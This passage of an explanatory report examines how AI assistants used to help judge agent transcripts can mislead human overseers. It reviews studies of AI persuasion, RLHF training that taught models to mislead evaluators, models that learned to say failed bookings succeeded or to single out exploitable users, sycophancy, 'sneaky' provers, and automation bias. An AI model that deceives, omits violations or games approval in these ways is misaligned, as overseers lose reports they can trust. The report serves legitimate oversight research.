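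*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a task closer to AI-assisted judging, because the assistant searched a collection too large for the person to read through. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

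Only 22.3% of the people who used this chatbot reported any bias. In another group, the researchers warned people in advance and labeled every sponsored book, but 55.5% still chose one, and the drop was not statistically significant. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, fewer people noticed a bias (14.6%), but fewer chose a sponsored book (40.7%). A slanted assistant might likewise have to push less hard to get past an attentive judge.

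Readers had little reason to resist, though, because a sponsored book could be as enjoyable as any other. A judge who knew the assistant favored acceptance would have more reason to look for what it left out.

### Why answers full of facts persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that much of AI models' persuasive effect comes from the number of factual claims they make. In the study, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK, using different strategies such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or supplying facts and evidence.

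Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but the share for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its prompt emphasized information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

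Falsehoods did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a byproduct of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested this explanation. Newer models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses. The researchers then held some of the AI's messages to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. This cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared.

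Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A longer report could make a judge more confident simply because it is longer. An assistant could correctly list 37 things that the agent did properly during the migration and never mention the deleted log. A word limit might weaken this effect, but it would also give a biased assistant an excuse to leave out the deletion.

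### When there is a right answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions. Unlike most political questions, these have right answers, so researchers can tell when someone who changed their mind made a mistake. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

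People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

These figures suggest that an assistant would break even if it argued for the right answer about 55% of the time. Accuracy would then be 0.55 × 82.4 + 0.45 × 55.1, or about 70%, the same as with no assistant. An assistant that was right more often would help on average, but people could still accept a lot of unacceptable behavior if all the assistant's errors were calling such behavior "acceptable". The calculation assumes that people would trust an assistant equally however often it was right, which is unlikely.

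### From voters and shoppers to judges

A trained judge has some protection that these participants lacked. A judge can apply a written standard, while many of the participants started with no strong view. A judge can also check claims against the transcript, whereas Liu and colleagues banned web searches during the quiz.

But a standard helps only with part of the task. A judge who knows that agents must never delete protected records will probably resist an argument that such deletions are fine. The same judge has no prior view about what the agent did at step 212, and depends on the assistant to point it out. General knowledge of the subject may not help much either. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

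Findings about opinions may also not apply to verdicts, which are decisions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue produced the fewest. Marking a transcript "unacceptable" is probably more like stating an opinion than signing a petition. If a rejection would delay a product launch, however, an assistant might try to make the judge less willing to act on their opinion rather than try to change it.

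Much of the measured effect may also come from rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of mind, so a participant who moved money after a sound explanation of risk counted the same as one who moved it out of fear. Under non-explicit steering, more than 90% of the replies about policy contained none of the eight cues.

Rational persuasion cannot explain all of these results, though. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest. Claude lowered quiz scores by arguing for wrong answers.

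Judges would also see many cases from the same assistant, which could help them learn when to distrust it. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders but lost around one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People went along with Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer it argued against, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

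People could catch Claude out in this way only if they were confident of the right answer themselves. Judges reading a long transcript will rarely be that confident, unless the company includes some transcripts whose faults they already know.

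## Does training an assistant on human approval teach it to mislead?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. An assistant could also become misleading without such instruction if its developers train it on people's approval. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, the developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then they train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers rely on this method when they have no answer key. A company that wants an assistant to write good reports on its agents' transcripts also lacks one.

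### How approval and correctness come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The *oracle reward* is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.
- The *human reward* is the rating that one person gives under a time limit. People miss subtle errors, and they tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
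- The *proxy reward* is the automatic score that the developers use in training. It usually comes from a reward model that has learned to imitate people's ratings, mistakes included.

Training directly raises only the proxy. If evaluators could always tell right answers from wrong ones, a model could win more approval only by being right more often. On hard cases they can't, and a second route opens up:

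approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and evaluators approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. To gain as much by being right more often, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favor whichever is easier to learn.

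An evaluator who approves a wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake as a judge who accepts unacceptable behavior. If judges rate the assistant's reports right after reading them, the assistant may well score higher for reporting that it found no violations in the billing migration than for admitting that it couldn't tell whether step 212 broke a rule. Training on these ratings would reward the assistant for being believed, whatever its verdict, so it could produce confident false alarms as well as false reassurance.

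### What happened to the evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on people. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct decisions.

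For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

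| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that people approved) rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. The researchers calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up judging incorrectly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

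On the reading task, the trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence more convincingly, and argued consistently for wrong answers where the earlier version had sometimes contradicted itself. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet evaluators typically needed just one test to find a failure in programs like it. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazy.

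For comparison, the researchers trained models on the oracle reward. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxies. This fits the idea that the flaw lies in the reward, since the training method was otherwise the same.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe is almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A company that has tested its detectors only on models deliberately trained to sabotage their work therefore can't assume those detectors would catch an assistant that became misleading by accident.

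### The story the reward model never saw

The study presents its setup as standard RLHF, but that claim is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

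The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the version with the general reward by switching to a newer model that could take in longer texts, having it reason before answering, and giving the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In a further run, they removed the story but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, as it had with the original code. Their summary attributes the original result entirely to the missing text, but given this run, the choice of model or the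 lack of reasoning must have mattered too.

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the limits as part of the design, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. The original paper doesn't discuss this, although a table in its appendix leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs.

The critique did not repeat the human study, so it offers no direct evidence against the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. It also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward, or the programming task. It did find that the original study's code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critique agrees that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and it considers the risk plausible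 for future models. It disputes the size of the effect and the claim that ordinary RLHF on paid evaluators' ratings produces it.

The flawed setup is still informative about AI-assisted oversight, because a judge who reads only the assistant's summary of a 340-step transcript is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story. But the assistant has read the transcript and could win approval by being right, which Wen's reading model mostly could not. Neither the original experiment nor the repaired one tests an informed assistant with an uninformed evaluator.

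### When only the assistant has the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the customer and rated the service as soon as the conversation ended. The ratings rose while the simulated customers' purchases got worse. In one case, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. So a model may learn to mislead an evaluator who can't see the facts, even when the model can.

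To fix this, they propose delaying the rating. A language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after learning the simulated outcome. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help, because it runs separately from the conversation and the chatbot can't improve the outcome by sounding optimistic.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained on delayed ratings (3.69). Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. For the first chatbot, immediate satisfaction had no significant correlation with how well the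 purchase turned out, so anyone monitoring its immediate ratings would have learned almost nothing about whether it helped customers.

In the migration case, a delayed rating would mean scoring the assistant's report after an auditor has asked for the access record and the company has failed to produce it. This works only if someone asks for the record. In the shopping study, the researchers had the advantage of knowing beforehand which feature mattered to each customer.

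### Feedback from users

Paid evaluators see answers from many models, and the model usually has little information about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users are easier to exploit. The researchers trained a safety-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues.

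One of their scenarios resembles agent oversight. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned instead to talk people out of the trip without saying anything false, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

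The researchers simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were likely to reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users from their background details and encouraged their harmful behavior, while treating everyone else properly. After training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts.

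Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will rate it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many people share. An assistant that works daily with the same few judges and remembers what each of them liked could also exploit their individual weaknesses. The experiment shows what training can do when feedback is exploitable, but not how often real feedback is exploitable. The users were language models, and the researchers describe one of the four scenarios as unrealistic.

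At least one case comes from a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

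Some expert testers said before the launch that the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users who tried it liked it. User approval had also been part of the training reward, so using approval to judge the result was a poor way to catch problems that the reward had caused.

### Is there a limit to how much flattery people want?

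In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. People found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the ordinary model, and trusted it less. But versions told to be sycophantic were rated no better than the ordinary model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual.

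Training on approval may therefore make a model agreeable to a certain degree and keep it there, somewhat less accurate than it could be. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that selecting the replies a standard reward model scored highest neither reduced nor greatly increased the frequency of replies that could undermine users' own judgment.

This is mildly reassuring about flattery, which people can notice and tire of. It is weaker evidence about omissions, because a judge can't mark down a report for leaving out the administrator's note without knowing that the note exists. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that when models learn to raise their reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, they become indifferent to truth in ways that go beyond sycophancy. One is *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, which is how an assistant could use three passes out of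 ten to steer a judge.

### Training for answers that people can check

If approval rewards persuasion, developers could train on correctness wherever they have an answer key, but this can make a model's explanations harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school math and rewarded only right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on. When Wen and colleagues trained their reading model on the oracle reward, it was right more often, but its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators tended to answer "unsure".

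Kirchner and colleagues' solution is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practices two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the training data for a fresh verifier, and the next round begins.

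When a solution convinces the verifier more than average, the prover gains the solution's score if the solution suits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Among these solutions, the more convincing an error is, the more the helpful prover loses. Plain approval training would instead give the most convincing error the highest reward.

The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check, and they were. Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes grew subtler, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. In another flawed pilot, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and found no significant change in people's accuracy.

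The prover-verifier game made the prover less accurate than training on correctness alone, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. Their solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator, while their version of the older method scored 22.3%. They suggest that this last score may be so low partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

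A company would need to be careful using this method to train an oversight assistant. Kirchner and colleagues used one model with two different prompts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so the finished assistant would also have practiced writing errors that people miss. The method needs right answers to train on, and the researchers left open whether a model trained this way would still write checkable solutions in subjects without them.

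Reports on behavior also differ from math solutions because they can leave out what a reader needs to check them. A math solution has to contain every step that leads to its answer, so a careful reader can find the fault on the page. A report on the migration could be correct and easy to check in every line without mentioning the note at step 40.

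## Why do people defer to a machine that is not trying to persuade them?

An honest assistant can miss the administrator's note and leave it out of its report. The judge could still find the note in the transcript, but people who already have a machine's answer often stop looking. This is called automation bias, and psychologists were studying it in cockpits long before people used language models to help judge other AI systems.

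### Missed gauges and false alarms

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested whether a computer aid makes people less watchful. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarizes the experiment, and Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives more of the design. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right, and warned the aided group that the aid was not always right.

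The aid failed to flag six events, and people using it missed 41% of them. People without it missed only 3%. Another six times, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and people followed it 65% of the time. Psychologists call the first mistake an *error of omission* and the second an *error of commission*. A judge makes an error of omission by accepting the migration because the assistant's report doesn't mention the deletion. It is an error of commission if the judge accepts the migration on the assistant's recommendation, even though the note and the delete command are on the same screen.

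The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" next to every prompt made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of false prompts people followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many events.

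Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. A company that asks its judges whether they check the assistant's claims could likewise get sincere but misleading answers.

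### Attention and belief

In the experiment with the 80 students, they could have checked the aid by glancing at a gauge, but they didn't. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains such lapses in terms of attention. Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from *complacency*, the habit of monitoring a machine too little, but the review brings the two together. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The joystick needed constant attention, while the gauges had an aid that usually worked, so the gauges were the obvious thing to neglect.

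A judge with many transcripts to review is in a similar position. The judge may never open step 212, may open it but miss the deleted file's name, or may notice the deletion but give the recommendation more weight. Showing step 212 on the screen prevents only the first of these errors.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with *confirmation bias*, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confirmation bias* as the more general tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. A judge shows automation bias if they suspect the deletion was wrong but drop the suspicion when the assistant recommends "acceptable". Confirmation bias can occur without an assistant, as when a judge reads the administrator's note as probably out of date because they have always found this agent reliable.

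The two can also work together. Once a judge adopts the assistant's verdict, they interpret the rest of the transcript to fit that belief. Recchia and colleagues add that even highly trained judges may start with such a belief, because they assume that a system they are paid to evaluate must be very competent.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves, or of verifying the AI's answer, against the ease of accepting it. This would explain why people rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss but accept an AI's answer to a tedious question.

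In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people followed wrong answers equally often whether or not the AI explained itself. When it was hard, they followed fewer wrong answers if they had an explanation, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, as did a larger payment for correct answers.

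A simple version of this trade-off says that checking is worthwhile when

chance the assistant is wrong × chance of catching the error × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of checking

Suppose the assistant is wrong about one transcript in ten, and a judge who reads a whole transcript catches three-quarters of its errors. If each reading takes two hours, the judge spends about 27 hours per error caught. If the assistant instead points to the two steps that matter, and checking them takes two minutes, the judge spends about 27 minutes. This shortcut works only when the assistant points to the right steps. An assistant that missed the note can't direct the judge to it, so omissions still take a long time to catch.

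Improving the assistant makes checking even less attractive. If it were wrong only once in a hundred transcripts, the judge would have to read for about 267 hours to catch one error. The judge has to do the reading, but a wrong verdict mostly harms the company and its customers, so a judge could skip a check that the company would gladly have paid for.

This account fits the maze results, but it fits the simulator results less well, because checking there took almost no effort. One could reply that even a glance takes a lot of effort for someone who is busy looking at something else. But that makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any failure to check could then count as evidence that checking took a lot of effort.

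### Puzzles with a chatbot

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces is still limited. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) recently tested for this bias in three experiments with 1,372 people, most of them online and the rest in a laboratory. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

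Most participants could consult GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. It had no stake in what people answered.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The table compares accuracy with the unaided baseline in the first and third experiments. The chatbot columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult it.

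| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*: people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing their own. But the 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some people who "followed" the chatbot would have written the same thing without it. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of overreliance in the sense of errors beyond the unaided rate. If that whole drop came from puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, their accuracy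 on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct, but a company that sent only the verdicts its judges were least confident in for a second review would miss many of the errors the judges had taken from the assistant.

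### Time, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Their unaided accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no limit. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the deadline lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People followed wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those who rejected a wrong answer had less time to find the right one. Pooling the three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and gave the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 points less often than people without time pressure.

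In the third experiment, some people could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without the rewards and feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious in general.

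The improvement looks less impressive when compared with unaided accuracy, because incentives and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone (see the table). When the chatbot was wrong, people given incentives and feedback scored 18.7 points below their unaided accuracy, while people under ordinary conditions scored 11.7 points below theirs. The difference between these drops is uncertain because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback made the drop smaller.

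The experiment also can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the feedback. A company could easily pay judges for accuracy on transcripts with known faults, but it can't tell them whether they were right about transcripts that nobody else has judged. If most of the benefit came from the feedback, much less of it would carry over to oversight.

### Isn't it sensible to trust a better judge?

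Deference is often a good policy for an individual decision. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since relying on a statistically superior system can be the best choice. To see the effect on oversight, suppose an assistant judges 900 of 1,000 transcripts correctly, while a person working alone is right 75% of the time. Assume their errors are independent, so the person alone would also be right about roughly 75 of the 100 transcripts the assistant misjudges.

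If they worked separately, the judge and the assistant would disagree about 300 transcripts. The judge would be right about 75 of these and the assistant about the other 225. A judge who knows only that the assistant disagrees should therefore expect the assistant to be right three times out of four.

Now suppose the judge sees the assistant's verdict first, and follows it 93% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. These are roughly the rates in the first puzzle experiment.

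| | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 | Assistant's errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge works alone | 750 | 75 |
| Judge usually follows the assistant | 857 | 20 |
| Judge always follows the assistant | 900 | 0 |

As judges defer more, their average accuracy rises but they catch fewer of the assistant's errors. The judge in the middle row overrides the assistant 83 times but is right only 20 times, so complete deference scores higher. A company that cared only about the share of correct verdicts would do best to remove the judge.

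The flight simulator produced a similar trade-off. Across all 100 events, people with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for people without it. Skitka notes that the aided group performed almost exactly as well as the aid itself, which was right on 88 events. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI.

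Which errors remain matters a great deal for training. Suppose all 100 of the assistant's errors are transcripts in which an agent deleted a protected file. The judge working alone would penalize 75 of them, and the judge who usually follows the assistant would penalize 20. The second judge is more accurate overall, but an agent trained on that judge's verdicts could learn that it can usually delete protected files without penalty. The first judge's additional errors would also do harm, particularly by punishing acceptable behavior. But if they were spread randomly across many kinds of behavior, they would not teach the agent any one bad habit as consistently.

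Deference also keeps the company from discovering the assistant's blind spot. The 75 errors that the judge could catch are all among the 300 disagreements, which appear only if the judge reaches a verdict separately. If the assistant has influenced every verdict the company has, the company can't easily tell whether the assistant is right 90% of the time, which was the reason for trusting it.

Assuming independent errors probably overestimates the judge's accuracy, because transcripts that confuse an assistant are often hard for people too. Jain and colleagues measured 61.5% unaided accuracy on difficult sentences that their assistant got wrong. At that rate, the judge working alone would catch about 62 of the 100 errors. The judge would catch more if people and the assistant tended to fail on different cases, for example because they knew different things.

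### Knowledge the assistant lacks

In one influential experiment, people working with a model did outperform both the model alone and their own unaided efforts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a method called *sandwiching*, which tests whether ordinary participants can get reliable answers out of a model that is more capable than they are at a task but less capable than experts. Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. One set came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects from high school to professional level. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question.

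| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants described questioning the model actively, as one would want a judge to do. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, reset the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asked for individual facts before asking for an answer. On the reading task, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

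Each analysis included only four participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth from each task for scoring far above the others, and above the model, when working alone. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The researchers acknowledge that people sometimes accepted plausible false claims and gave confident answers that were wrong.

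Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a simpler explanation for some of the gain. On the exam questions, people were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who did this could score higher than both the model and their own unaided result without detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

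By a rough calculation, this strategy would give a score of about 76% on the exam questions, almost exactly what people with the model achieved. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, an unaided score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they keep those and take the model's answer to the other 57%, on which the model is right 57.2% of the time. Their score would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 0.76. The same calculation for the reading task gives about 72%, somewhat less than the actual 76.8%. One possible reason for the difference is that participants could check the model's quotations against the story but had nothing to check its claims against on the exam questions.

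The calculation doesn't prove that participants behaved this way. People often know part of an answer, and the model may have done better or worse on the questions they didn't know. Long conversations may also have gone badly because people had them when the questions were harder. But the exam task is no longer much evidence that people can cross-examine a model successfully. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, which used questions chosen so that few participants would know the answers, people with a model scored 71%, below the model's 75%.

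The strategy of answering what one knows and deferring on the rest also becomes less useful as models improve. If the assistant knows everything the judge knows, the judge has no advantage on any question, and the strategy gives the same results as always deferring.

A person judging behavior may have an advantage that a person answering exam questions does not, which is knowledge of relevant facts missing from the transcript. The judge may know, for example, that the company is in a dispute over who viewed a customer's account, or that the administrator's notes are always binding. Such knowledge could justify overriding even a very capable assistant. But the judge can use it only after learning that the agent deleted the log, and may depend entirely on the assistant to learn that.

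## What happens when an AI explanation is convincing and wrong?

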